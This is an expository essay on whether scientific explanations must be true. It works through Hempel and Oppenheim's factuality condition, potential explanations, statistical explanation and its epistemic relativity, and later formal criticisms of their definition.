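# Must explanations be true? Hempel's factuality condition and the idea of a potential explanation

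## Hempel's account of explanation and its four conditions

A scientific explanation answers a "why" question, such as why the planets move in ellipses or why a gas expands when heated. A philosophical theory of explanation tries to state what such an answer needs in order to succeed. The most influential such theory of the twentieth century is Carl Hempel's, which he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. According to Wesley Salmon's history of the debate, *The First Decade (1948-57)*, hardly anybody discussed their paper for ten years. After that, most philosophers who wrote about explanation either built on it or attacked it. One of the theory's requirements, the factuality condition, is that the statements that do the explaining must be true.

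An everyday case shows why people hesitate over this requirement, obvious as it sounds. A man named Jones lies dead in his kitchen, and someone reports that the butler killed him with an axe because of an old grudge. The report would account for the death if it were true, but the butler is innocent. In January 2008, a reader put nearly this case to the website AskPhilosophers. The story about the grudge seemed "very explanatory" to the reader, but it also seemed false to say that anyone had explained the murder. The philosopher of science Marc Lange (2008) replied that, at least sometimes, a sentence like "Jones died because the butler killed him with an ax" is false if the butler did no such thing, just as years of smoking cannot have given Jones lung cancer if Jones never smoked.

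Philosophers ask whether explanation is "factive", meaning that it applies only to truths. "Knows" is factive, unlike "believes", because nobody can know that the butler did it unless he did. If explanation is factive, then "A explains B" can be correct only when A and B are both true. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018), in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, call this the least remarkable requirement of their theory, and they appeal to common usage, in which a false proposition is not the actual explanation of anything. Bertrand, in *We Need Non-Factive Metaphysical Explanation*, grants that factivity is the orthodox view of metaphysical explanation, the kind in which more basic facts account for less basic ones without causing them. But he objects that philosophers constantly defend a view by saying that it explains more than its competitors, even though views that contradict each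 other cannot all be true.

### The thermometer

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) begins with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly before rising quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks to fill the larger space inside. The column then rises because the mercury, once heated, expands considerably more than the glass.

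Some of the statements in this account are general laws and others describe the particular case. Written out, with L for the laws and C for the particular conditions, they are roughly these:

- L1: Glass expands when heated.
- L2: Mercury expands when heated, and by considerably more than glass.
- L3: Glass conducts heat poorly.
- C1: This thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury.
- C2: It went into hot water.
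- E: The mercury column first dropped and then rose.

The list is not quite complete (Hempel and Oppenheim say "among others" of the particular conditions), but once it is, E follows from the rest by logic alone. They call E the *explanandum*, Latin for "what is to be explained", and the premises together the *explanans*, "what explains". In 1948 they used "explanandum" only for the sentence that describes the event. Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) also uses it for the event itself, as do most later writers.

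The general pattern is an argument with two sorts of premise:

$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \dots, L_r}{E}$$

Hempel called an explanation of this form deductive-nomological (D-N), where "nomological" means roughly "having to do with laws". Laws themselves can be explained in the same way. For example, an astronomer can derive the regularities in the motion of double stars from the laws of celestial mechanics, and the premises of that derivation may all be laws, with no statements of particular conditions.

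In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the 1965 essay that restated his theory, Hempel said that a deduction explains an event because it shows that the event was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws. Someone who knew L1 to L3 and saw the thermometer going into the water could have predicted the dip.

### What each condition rules out

Plenty of arguments have some resemblance to the thermometer case and explain nothing. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions to keep them out:

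- R1: The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
- R2: The explanans must contain general laws, and the deduction must need them.
- R3: The explanans must have empirical content, so that experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test it.
- R4: The sentences of the explanans must be true.

R1 is stricter than ordinary talk. People say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed, but the accident can't be deduced from that alone, since many cars stay upright after such a blowout. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted some incomplete explanations of this kind. When someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was put into hot tea, the missing premises are easy to supply, and asking for them would be pedantic. They were more critical of explanations that trace the peculiarities of a painter's work to a neurosis. Such an explanation may contain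 a real clue, but in general the missing premises can't be supplied, and at best it points to a correlation worth investigating.

R2 excludes valid arguments that fail to explain their conclusions because they contain no law. Hempel's 1965 example comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that when he set hot tumblers upside down on a plate, soap bubbles swelled out from under the rims and then shrank back. The argument "The bubbles first expanded and then receded; therefore the bubbles first expanded" is valid and its premise is true, but it doesn't explain why the bubbles expanded. They expanded because the glass warmed the cool air trapped inside. Not every generalization can serve as the law. If every member of a certain school board happens to be bald and Harry Smith sits on the board, it follows that Smith is bald, but these facts don't explain why he is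 bald.

R3 excludes accounts that no observation could count against. Hempel and Oppenheim mention the idea that some animals mimic their surroundings because this serves a purpose built into the design of the universe. They also discuss the "entelechy", a vital force that some biologists invoked to explain what living things do. They objected that the vitalists had no indirect way to test claims about entelechies and no general laws about them, so the account violated both R3 and R2. Gravitational fields are also invisible, but physicists can test claims about them indirectly and have general laws that give a field's strength and the motion of bodies in it.

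R3 is redundant, as Hempel and Oppenheim knew. An explanans that satisfies R1 entails a sentence about some observable event, so it already has a testable consequence and therefore satisfies R3. They listed R3 separately because so many would-be explanations fail it.

The remaining case, the innocent butler, concerns R4. The effect of R4 is easier to see in an argument that meets the other three conditions, such as this one about a thermometer. Glass keeps exactly the same volume when heated. Mercury, when heated, first shrinks a little and then swells past its old volume. This thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it was put into hot water. Therefore, the column first dropped and then rose. The conclusion follows from the premises. The deduction depends on general statements about glass and mercury, and anyone with a glass rod and a good gauge could test the one about glass.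 The argument also fits what happened in the hot water as well as the correct account does. But both general statements are false, and R4 is the only one of the four conditions that excludes the argument.

Hempel and Oppenheim marked this difference in their paper by grouping R1 to R3 as "logical" conditions and putting R4 under its own heading as the "empirical" condition. A reader can check the first three by examining what the sentences mean and what follows from them, but checking R4 requires investigating glass and mercury.

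As Hempel remarked in 1965, only a true statement counts as a law in the strict sense, so R2 already requires the laws to be true. Truth is left to R4 alone if R2 requires only "lawlike" sentences, which have every feature of a law except, possibly, truth. On that reading, the false story about the mercury meets R1 to R3 and is what Hempel called a potential explanation: an argument that meets all the requirements except, possibly, R4. Hempel and Oppenheim considered having R4 require strong evidence instead of truth, but decided against it because the same account would then be a correct explanation one year and not the next.

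### True premises that explain nothing

Truth alone is not enough for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that a field guide to birds may describe a species with perfect accuracy without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about it. Hempel's three other conditions exclude the field guide. The problem for his account was the discovery of arguments that meet all four conditions and still do not explain.

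The best known concerns a flagpole. A vertical pole of height $h$ stands on level ground in sunshine and casts a shadow of length $s$. If the sun is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, then, because light travels in straight lines,

$$\tan\theta = \frac{h}{s}.$$

Suppose the pole is 80 feet high and the sun is at 45 degrees. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow must be 80 feet long, and this is a good explanation of its length. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun. This second deduction meets all four of Hempel's conditions: it is valid, it needs the law that light travels in straight lines, it can be tested with a tape measure, and its premises are true. Yet nobody who wondered why the pole is 80 feet high would accept the shadow as the reason. They would want to know about the people who put the pole up and what they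 wanted it for.

Hempel published a version of this case in 1962, with an observer 80 feet away in place of the shadow, and credited it to his colleague Sylvain Bromberger. Bromberger's own version, published in 1966, used the Empire State Building instead of a flagpole. Hempel also gave a similar example of his own. A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to complete a full swing, and the law of the pendulum lets one calculate either figure from the other, yet people accept the length as explaining the period much more readily than the reverse.

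Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, gives the usual answer to what is missing, which is that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Hempel was not persuaded. He argued that, with everything else held fixed, nobody can change the angle without changing the height of the pole, so it is wrong to think that we control the one and the other merely follows. He suspected that our everyday sense of what explains what relies on too many unexamined ideas about causes and purposes to settle the matter. This is hard to accept as a defence of the shadow argument, because anyone who wants a shorter shadow at a given hour has to shorten the pole.

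However, causation may not account for every explanation. At every moment, some two opposite points on the equator have the same temperature. Khalifa and colleagues explain this with a mathematical theorem. The temperature at a point minus the temperature at the opposite point has the same size but the opposite sign halfway round the equator. Since temperature varies continuously, this difference must be zero somewhere in between. The explanation includes no cause, yet it runs in only one direction, because the matching temperatures do not explain the theorem.

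Besides getting the direction of explanation wrong, an argument can cite something irrelevant. In an example of Salmon's, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and no male who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, so Jones does not get pregnant. The premises and conclusion are all true, but the pills have nothing to do with why Jones does not get pregnant.

These cases count against the claim that the four conditions are *sufficient* for an explanation. They are not counterexamples to R4, which requires truth only as a *necessary* condition, because their premises are true. A false account may fail to explain for a reason other than its falsehood, such as the one that defeats the shadow argument, so the useful cases for testing R4 are those where falsehood is the only defect.

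R4 does not depend on the D-N model either. The philosopher Michael Scriven denied that an explanation has to be an argument or mention a law. On his view, someone who says that a knee striking the desk caused an inkwell to tip over has already given a complete explanation. Hempel answered that a speaker who says "caused" tacitly claims that some law connects the two events. Whoever is right, the sentence does not explain the spilt ink if the knee never touched the desk. Hempel made the same point about a burnt haystack. Anyone who says that a dropped cigarette caused the fire is claiming, first of all, that someone dropped a cigarette. Khalifa and colleagues also keep truth as a condition, though they replace strict deduction with a looser kind of inference that new information can upset.

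### Several questions in one

The question "Must explanations be true?" can be asked about the explanans or the explanandum, and the answers can differ. R4 concerns only the explanans, as does the case of the butler. If a D-N explanation satisfies R4, its explanandum is also true, because a valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion. But people also offer reasons for things that never happened. If Jones died of an axe wound, one can ask whether someone who gives an excellent account of why he drowned has explained anything.

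The false story about the mercury still has a valid deduction and testable generalizations, which raises the question of what a false account is worth. Hempel himself said in 1965 that the phlogiston theory, which chemists had long since discarded, "afforded an explanation" for certain aspects of combustion.

Khalifa and colleagues write that the explanans and explanandum must be "(approximately)" true, because the Empire State Building is very unlikely to stand at exactly 90 degrees to Fifth Avenue and measure exactly 1,454 feet. The same goes for any flagpole. If R4 requires strict truth, it rules out the derivation of the shadow's length from the pole's height, which was supposed to count as a good explanation.

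## Why Hempel required truth and not just strong evidence

Nobody can check a law of nature against every case it covers, so scientists accept or reject explanations on the evidence they have. A rule that required only strong evidence might therefore seem to fit scientific practice better than R4. Hempel and Oppenheim considered such a rule, which required all the relevant evidence available to strongly support the explanans, whether or not it was true.

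Hempel and Oppenheim argued against requiring only strong evidence. Suppose the evidence at some early date strongly supports a scientific account, but later findings count heavily against it. Under the evidence-only rule, the account was a correct explanation at first and stopped being one when the unfavourable evidence came in. But people do not talk that way. They say that the account was probably correct as far as anyone could tell at the time, but that it now very probably is not correct and never was. Requiring truth fits this usage, because a statement does not become false when someone finds evidence against it.

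The evidence rule also wrongly excludes true explanations that nobody has evidence for yet. The mercury in a thermometer dips because the glass expands, and this was the reason even before anyone had measured how glass expands. Under the evidence rule, the expansion began to explain the dip only once somebody had measured it.

### Bode's formula

Hempel and Oppenheim made the same argument about laws, using a formula for the distances of the planets from the sun that the astronomer Johann Bode put forward in the 1770s. If the earth's distance counts as 1, the formula in modern notation is

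$$d = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n,$$

where $n$ is 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. (Mercury gets 0.4 alone, and nobody knew of anything at $n = 3$.) It fitted the known planets well, and for several decades new discoveries improved its record.

| Body | Year of discovery | Distance by the formula | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
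| Ceres (an asteroid, at $n = 3$) | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Bode's formula for the planets' distances from the sun failed for Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846. Hempel and Oppenheim thought nobody would say that the formula was a law in the 1770s and stopped being one when Neptune was found. We would say that the early evidence made it probable that the formula was a law, and that the later evidence made it practically certain that it was not. The same goes for explanations that use the formula. Someone in 1810 might have explained why Uranus is about 19 times as far from the sun as the earth is by deducing this from it. If strong evidence were enough, that would have been a correct explanation for 36 years.

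They admitted in a footnote that requiring truth means nobody can ever definitely know that a statement about nature is a law. Saying that a statement S is true is logically equivalent to asserting S, so the claim that S is true can't be more certain than S. Evidence can make a general statement about nature more or less probable but never certain. Since a D-N explanation needs at least one law, nobody can definitely know that they have a D-N explanation either.

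### Two meanings of "correct"

By 1962 Hempel no longer trusted the 1948 argument. He called it "of questionable merit" because it relied on an idea of "correct" explanation that his definition did not contain. "Correct" might mean that the explanans is true, or that the available evidence supports it. Unlike truth, support depends on the date, so someone who had support in mind would find nothing odd in an explanation that was correct in 1810 and incorrect in 1850. The argument therefore persuades only those who already take "correct" to mean "true".

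Hempel kept the truth requirement and used a separate term for evidential support. A potential explanation is a *true explanation* if its explanans is true. It is more or less *well confirmed* by a body of evidence according to how strongly that evidence confirms its explanans. He suggested that if logicians could measure this support as a probability, the probability of the explanans could serve as the probability of the explanation. In 1965 he kept the same three-way division and added that anyone appraising an explanation's empirical soundness should consider how far the total relevant evidence supports it.

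Whether an explanation is true is a separate question from whether it is well confirmed. If we grant that Bode's formula is the kind of statement that could have been a law, the 1810 account of Uranus's distance was well confirmed but false. The account of the dipping mercury was true even when nobody had evidence for it.

Hempel may have given up more than he needed to, because the argument works without the word "correct". It is natural to say that Bode's formula did not explain the distance of Uranus in 1810, although astronomers had some reason to think it did. This gives R4 some support, but it doesn't settle the matter, because it is only evidence about how people use the verb "explain", and they use it inconsistently (Hempel's own remark about phlogiston supports the opposite usage).

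### Is the condition idle?

The footnote about laws raises an objection to R4. If nobody can ever establish for certain that an explanans is true, R4 seems to make no difference. Two chemists with the same evidence will accept the same explanations today, even if one requires truth and the other only strong support.

R4 sets a condition for being an explanation, which is different from being justified in offering one. Evidence matters to justification because it is evidence that the account really is an explanation. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, illustrates this with the silly notion of a "well-confirmed chair". We understand the phrase because we already know what a chair is, and we take a well-confirmed chair to be something we have good reason to believe is a chair. Likewise, a well-confirmed D-N explanation is an argument that we have good reason to believe is a true D-N explanation.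 Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, uses the example of a bird. He sees something move in the bushes, hears the call of a cactus wren, and looks through his binoculars until he has excellent evidence for a cactus wren. His evidence is for a real bird, and he would have no reason to use the binoculars if it were not.

The condition also makes a practical difference when the evidence changes. If new evidence counts against an account, a chemist who requires truth has to withdraw the claim that it was an explanation, while one who requires only strong support can say that it was an explanation at the time. And if a lack of certainty made the truth condition pointless, it would do the same to conditions far outside science. Nobody can be absolutely certain who killed Jones, but "the butler killed him" is still false if the butler did not.

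This defence of R4 requires an account of explanation that doesn't mention what anybody knows. Hempel had one for deductive explanations, but he came to think that none was possible for statistical explanations of single events.

### The streptococcus case

Hempel's example is a patient, John Jones, who recovers from a severe streptococcus infection after treatment with penicillin. No law guarantees recovery, since penicillin cures most such infections but not all. Let $S$ stand for a severe streptococcus infection, $P$ for treatment with penicillin, $R$ for recovery, and $j$ for Jones's illness. The explanation is then

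$$\frac{p(R, S \cdot P) \text{ is close to } 1 \qquad Sj \cdot Pj}{Rj} \quad [\text{makes practically certain}]$$

The expression $p(R, S \cdot P)$ means the probability of recovery among cases with both $S$ and $P$. The premises strongly support the conclusion that Jones recovers, but they do not entail it. Hempel called this an inductive-statistical explanation.

Some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin. If Jones has such a strain, the probability of recovery in cases like his is close to 0, so a second argument of the same form makes it practically certain that he does *not* recover. The premises of both arguments can all be true together. Hempel also gave a numerical example. If the probability that a November day in Stanford is warm and sunny is 0.95, then it is very likely that 27 November is warm and sunny. But if the 26th was cold and rainy, and only 20 per cent of the days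 that follow such a day are warm and sunny, then another argument gives a probability of 0.8 that the 27th is not warm and sunny.

Requiring true premises does not help here, because the premises are already true. Deductive explanations do not have this problem, because if two valid arguments have contradictory conclusions, at least one of them has a false premise. As Salmon points out, a valid deduction stays valid when one adds premises to it, while a single extra premise can make a strong inductive argument weak.

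Statistical laws cause a problem only when the explanandum is a particular event. The problem does not arise when a gambler asks why he has less than an even chance of throwing a double six in 24 throws of two dice, because the answer is a deduction. The chance of no double six is $(35/36)^{24}$, or about 0.51, which leaves about 0.49 for at least one. This explains one probability by deriving it from others, and Hempel was willing to call such explanations true.

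Hempel's solution was to judge an explanation against what scientists accept at a given time. Let $K$ be the set of all statements they accept then, some of which may be false. Suppose that an explanation puts a case in class $F$ and gives $r$ as the probability of the outcome in that class. If $K$ and the explanation's premises together put the case in a narrower class within $F$, they must also imply that the probability of the outcome in that narrower class is $r$. Hempel called this the *requirement of maximal specificity*. It rules out the original account of Jones's recovery once doctors know that he has a resistant strain.

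The requirement needs one exception. People who ask why Jones recovered usually know that he did, so $K$ implies that he belongs to the class of treated patients who recovered. The probability of recovery in that class is 1. If this probability counted, it would disqualify every statistical explanation of a known event, so Hempel excluded probabilities that, like this one, follow from mathematics alone.

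He then argued that two contradictory accounts could not both meet the requirement. Suppose one account puts a case in $F$, where outcome $G$ has probability $r_1$, and the other puts it in $H$, where not-$G$ has probability $r_2$. If $K$ contains the premises of both accounts, it puts the case in $F \cdot H$, the class of cases that are both $F$ and $H$. If both accounts meet the requirement, $G$ has probability $r_1$ in that class and not-$G$ has probability $r_2$. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are close to 1. Coffa reports that Richard Grandy found a fault in the requirement and that Hempel replaced it in 1968 with a more complicated one. Coffa says the proof supporting the new version makes an unjustified assumption. In the 1968 paper, *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, Hempel also stopped treating the requirement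 as a rough substitute for the general rule that inductive reasoning should use all the available evidence.

One of Hempel's own examples shows how far explanation now depends on knowledge. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so after 7.64 days a sample of 10 milligrams will almost certainly have shrunk to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams. This explains why a particular sample did so. But suppose that, against the odds, the sample still had 2.7 milligrams one hour before the end. If somebody weighed it then, the half-life no longer gives an acceptable explanation of the final mass, because such a large drop in the last hour was very unlikely. If nobody weighed it, the explanation is acceptable, even though the radon behaved in the same way in both cases.

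Hempel called this the *epistemic relativity* of statistical explanation. Salmon stresses that it differs from ordinary fallibility, since scientists can be wrong about any law, statistical or not. Once we accept the premises of a valid D-N argument, we may accept the explanation too. With a statistical argument, we must also ask whether anything else we know would change the probability. So whether a statistical argument is a potential explanation depends on what we know, regardless of whether its premises are true. Hempel himself concluded that the idea of a true explanation has no significant counterpart for inductive-statistical explanations.

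### Coffa's objection

Coffa asks what makes these arguments explanations if, as Hempel holds, there are no true statistical explanations. It can't be that we have good reason to believe they are true statistical explanations, since on Hempel's view nothing could be one. A causal D-N explanation explains because its premises pick out features of the world that, by law, are responsible for the event. If features of the world could be responsible for an event without making it certain, a description of them would be a true statistical explanation. Coffa argues that by denying there are any true statistical explanations, Hempel in effect denies that there are any statistical explanations of single events.

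Coffa adds that more knowledge would undermine statistical explanations. In a world where most Texans are rich and most philosophers are not, we might explain a Texan philosopher's finances by the proportion of rich people among Texan philosophers. But he may have been born at the moment a Chinese mandarin sneezed, and the proportion may be different among Texan philosophers born at such moments. If there is always some narrower class with a different proportion, we can accept the explanation only because we don't know about the sneeze. God would then have no statistical explanations, because he "knows too much".

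Hempel's position also contains a tension. His requirement is supposed to work for any consistent set $K$ of accepted statements. The set of all truths is consistent, and Coffa points out that nothing in Hempel's proofs excludes it. If $K$ is that set, the requirement no longer refers to anyone's knowledge, and the result is a definition of true statistical explanation, which Hempel had said was impossible. But the mandarin's sneeze is a reason to fear that nothing meets this definition.

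The argument is a strong criticism of Hempel because its main premise is his own. Coffa goes too far, though, in finding "not even a hint" in Hempel of why such arguments should explain. Hempel thought that an explanation shows that an event was to be expected, and what we should expect does depend on what we know. But a false account with strong evidence behind it can also show that an event was to be expected. Bode's formula did this for anyone who had not yet heard where Uranus was. If raising expectations is what makes an argument explanatory, it is hard to see why Hempel should insist on R4 in the deductive case.

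The argument is less damaging to statistical explanation in general. Salmon agrees with Coffa about Hempel. He says Hempel's statistical explanations only approximate an ideal, the D-N explanation, and compares them to show collies judged against an ideal that no actual dog can match. He suspects that Hempel was tacitly assuming determinism, the view that earlier conditions and laws fix everything that happens. That is doubtful, since Hempel described the laws of radioactive decay as purely statistical, and Salmon concedes that Hempel never argued from determinism. Salmon later asked, in *Indeterminism and Epistemic Relativization* (1977), whether Hempel's view makes indeterminism unintelligible.

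Salmon also uses radioactive decay to avoid the problem. As far as physicists can tell, no method of sorting the atoms in a sample picks out a group that decays at a different rate from the rest. If so, the half-life is maximally specific regardless of what anyone knows. Coffa suggests, more tentatively, that only differences connected to the outcome by a law of nature should count. A mandarin's sneeze has no such connection with anyone's wealth, even if the proportions happen to differ. In his later history, Salmon reports that Coffa called Hempel's conception of explanation "epistemic" and the alternatives, which appeal to objective probabilities, "ontic".

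Mellor (*Probable Explanation*, 1976) agrees with Hempel that an explanation must make its explanandum probable, but insists that the probability be objective, since people's expectations do not explain why coins land tails. A fair coin tossed ten times has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of landing tails at least once, and for Mellor that high chance results from the coin's fairness, which is a fact about the coin. A claim that the coin is fair can therefore be true or false, so R4 can apply again. If the coin is in fact weighted towards tails, an explanation that cites its fairness is false, however good the evidence was that the coin was fair.

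## What a potential explanation is

Hempel thought that a deductive explanation, unlike a statistical one, has a structure that does not depend on what anyone knows or on whether the premises are true. A potential explanation is an argument with that structure. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim tried to define the structure exactly for a small artificial language. The definition failed, mostly for reasons that have little to do with truth. Working through it still shows what an explanation requires apart from R4.

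### Laws that may be false

Hempel and Oppenheim took the word "lawlike" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A lawlike sentence is like a law but may be false. "All robins' eggs are greenish-blue" is lawlike, and would still be lawlike if some robin laid a brown egg.

According to Salmon, Hempel and Oppenheim required a lawlike sentence to be universal, to have unlimited scope, to mention no particular object, and to use only "purely qualitative" predicates. The last requirement excludes predicates whose meaning involves a particular object, such as "lunar" or "taller than the Eiffel Tower". It is needed because such predicates can get around the ban on mentioning particular objects. Even if every apple in a certain basket is red, that doesn't explain why one of them is red, and the ban seems to exclude this generalization. But Hempel and Oppenheim made up the word "ferple" for anything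 that is either an apple in that basket at that time or a sample of ferric oxide. "Everything ferple is red" mentions no particular object, and there is no limit to the number of things it covers. They admitted that they could not define purely qualitative predicates exactly.

The bans apply only to *fundamental* laws. Kepler's laws mention the sun, but they still count as *derivative* laws if they follow from fundamental ones.

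Even so, the four features don't separate laws from accidents. Salmon compares two sentences, both assumed true: no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. Both have all four features. Only the one about uranium is a law, because a few kilograms of enriched uranium are enough for a chain reaction, whereas nothing in physics rules out a gold sphere that large. Goodman's test classifies this pair correctly. A law supports claims about what *would* happen in cases that never arise, and we can say that a sphere of that mass, if there were one, would not be enriched uranium, but not that it would not be gold. Hempel pointed out in 1965, however, that this test relies on "would" statements, which are also hard to analyse. So "potential explanation" has been partly undefined from the start, because its definition uses "lawlike", which is itself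 partly undefined.

### The definition, step by step

Hempel and Oppenheim's language has names for individual things ($a$, $b$) and letters for properties ($P$, $Q$), so $Pa$ means that $a$ has the property $P$. In modern notation, $\forall x$ means "for every $x$", $\to$ means "if … then", $\lor$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". A *singular* sentence contains no variables such as $x$. A *basic* sentence, the simplest kind of singular sentence, either affirms or denies that a named thing has a property or that named things stand in a relation. An *essentially generalized* sentence begins with quantifiers such as $\forall x$ and is not equivalent to any singular sentence. The language has no numbers, so it can't express most of physics, but Hempel and Oppenheim thought even this simple case was far from trivial.

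They split the explanans into two parts. $T$ is a single sentence that contains all the general premises, and $C$ is a single sentence that contains all the particular ones. $E$ is the explanandum, a singular sentence. Their first step, numbered (7.5), states that $(T, C)$ is a potential explanans for $E$ *only if*:

1. $T$ is essentially generalized and $C$ is singular.
2. $E$ follows from $T$ and $C$ together, but not from $C$ alone.

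The words "not from $C$ alone" exclude derivations that don't need the law. "Mary is blonde" follows from the law of gravitation together with "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed", but it also follows from the second premise alone.

The next step, (7.6), restores the requirement of truth. $(T, C)$ is an explanans for $E$ if and only if it is a potential explanans, $C$ is true, and $T$ is a "theory". A theory here is a true generalized sentence that either names no particular thing or follows from true generalized sentences that name none. Theories include laws, and also sentences that use "there is", such as "for every comet, there is a tail that belongs to it".

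Here is a small example. A piece of copper wire conducts electricity, and somebody who takes it for rubber offers this account:

$$T: \forall x(Px \to Qx) \qquad C: Pa \qquad E: Qa$$

$P$ means "is made of rubber", $Q$ means "conducts electricity", and $a$ is the wire. $E$ follows from $T$ and $C$ together but not from $C$ alone, so the account satisfies (7.5). It fails (7.6) because rubber does not conduct electricity and the wire is not made of rubber. If $P$ means "is made of copper" instead, the account satisfies both.

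### Why is Mount Everest snowcapped?

Hempel and Oppenheim wrote "only if" in (7.5) because they saw that its conditions were too weak. Let $T$ be "All metals are good conductors of heat" and $E$ be "Mount Everest is snowcapped". Let $I$ be any instance of $T$, such as "If the Eiffel Tower is made of metal, it is a good conductor of heat", and let $C$ be the sentence $I \to E$.

In this kind of logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Everest is snowcapped, so $C$ is true. $T$ implies $I$, and $I$ together with $C$ implies $E$. $C$ alone does not imply $E$, because $C$ would also be true if $I$ were false. The argument therefore satisfies (7.5), and since its premises are true, the conductivity of metals would explain the snow on Everest. The same construction works for any law and any fact.

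The trouble is with $C$. Anyone who accepts $T$ has only one way to find out that $C$ is true, which is to find out that Everest is snowcapped. In effect, $E$ is being used to explain itself. Hempel and Oppenheim described verification in terms of basic sentences: to verify $C$ is to establish some set of basic sentences that implies it. They then added a third condition, which gives the full definition, (7.8). $(T, C)$ is a potential explanans for $E$ if and only if:

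1. $T$ is essentially generalized and $C$ is singular.
2. $E$ follows from $T$ and $C$ together.
3. $T$ is compatible with at least one set of basic sentences that implies $C$ but not $E$.

The wire example passes because the set containing only "this wire is rubber" implies $C$, does not imply that the wire conducts, and is compatible with the claim that all rubber conducts. The Everest argument fails because any set of basic sentences that implies $C$ without implying $E$ must make $I$ false. Such a set must therefore imply that the Eiffel Tower is metal and conducts heat badly, which contradicts $T$.

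The third condition requires that someone who accepts $T$ could verify $C$ without verifying $E$ in the process. The condition concerns verification rather than truth because, in any valid explanation, if $T$ is true then $C$ can't be true without $E$ being true as well.

A milder kind of self-explanation remains. "This wire conducts" is equivalent to the conjunction of "it is rubber or it conducts" and "it is not rubber or it conducts". The first half follows from $C$ and the second from $T$, so $C$ already contains part of the explanandum. Hempel and Oppenheim stated a theorem, without printing a proof, which implies that this happens in every explanation where $C$ is needed, and they decided to allow it.

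Hempel and Oppenheim offered no definition for explanations of laws, because they did not know how to distinguish derivations that explain a law from those that don't. For example, Kepler's laws follow (very nearly) from Newton's, and this derivation explains a great deal. But they also follow from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law about gases, which explains nothing.

### The definition fails

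Thirteen years later Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation*, proved that the definition still lets almost any theory explain almost any singular sentence. Salmon gives a version of their construction that starts from the theory that everyone is imperfect and ends with the fact that Hempel is male. Let $F$ mean "is imperfect", $G$ "is a philosopher" and $H$ "is male", and let $a$ be Hempel and $b$ be the philosopher W. V. Quine. The premises are

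$$T': \forall x \forall y\,(Fx \lor (Gy \to Hy)) \qquad C: (Fb \lor \neg Ga) \to Ha$$

$T'$ is, in effect, the claim that either everyone is imperfect or every philosopher is male. If everyone is imperfect, $T'$ is true. $C$ is the claim that if Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male. $C$ is true because Hempel is male.

The deduction goes by cases. If Quine is imperfect, $C$ implies that Hempel is male. If Quine is perfect, $T'$ implies that every philosopher is male. Hempel is then male if he is a philosopher, and if he isn't one, $C$ again implies that he is male. The third condition is also satisfied. "Quine is perfect" and "Hempel is a philosopher" together imply $C$, since they make its "if" part false. They don't imply that Hempel is male, and they are compatible with $T'$. They would contradict the original theory that everyone is imperfect, so the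 construction weakens that theory first. Salmon remarks that one could similarly start from the diminishing marginal utility of money, deduce a suitable theory from it, and explain the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, traced the problem to the third condition, which requires only that some suitable set of basic sentences *could* be true. Quine is not perfect, so nobody can verify $C$ in the way just described, but only by checking that Hempel is male. Kaplan also proved that if a theory fails to explain a true sentence $E$ only because $C$ is false, replacing $C$ with "$C$ or $E$" gives an explanans that satisfies the whole 1948 definition.

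Hempel and Oppenheim had noticed that "All mermaids are brunettes" counts as a law in their language, because there are no mermaids to make it false, and they saw no harm in that. But suppose Anna is a brunette. Then it is true that Anna is a mermaid or a brunette, and together with the law about mermaids this implies that she is a brunette. The argument meets the third condition, since "Anna is a mermaid" implies the premise, does not by itself imply that she is a brunette, and is compatible with the law. So by their definition, the law about mermaids explains the colour of Anna's hair. The butler example works in the same way. Nobody hit Jones with an axe, but it is true that somebody hit him with an axe or he is dead, and together with a law about the effects of axes this implies that he is dead. The formal version of R4 therefore did almost nothing to rule out explanations that rely on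 false statements of particular conditions.

Kaplan's own definition requires $C$ to be a conjunction of true basic sentences, such as "this wire is copper and it is dry". This excludes all the trick premises above, which are "if" and "or" sentences that are true because $E$ is true. He defines direct explanation only for an $E$ that is a basic sentence or several basic sentences joined by "or". A theory explains a more complicated sentence if that sentence follows from sentences the theory explains directly.

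Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963. As Salmon reports it, one first rewrites $C$ as clauses joined by "and", each made of basic sentences joined by "or". $E$ must not imply any of these clauses. In the example about Hempel, the clauses are "Quine is perfect or Hempel is male" and "Hempel is a philosopher or Hempel is male", and "Hempel is male" implies both. But Morgan (1970), in *Kim on Deductive Explanation*, showed that Kim's version can be trivialized in a very similar way.

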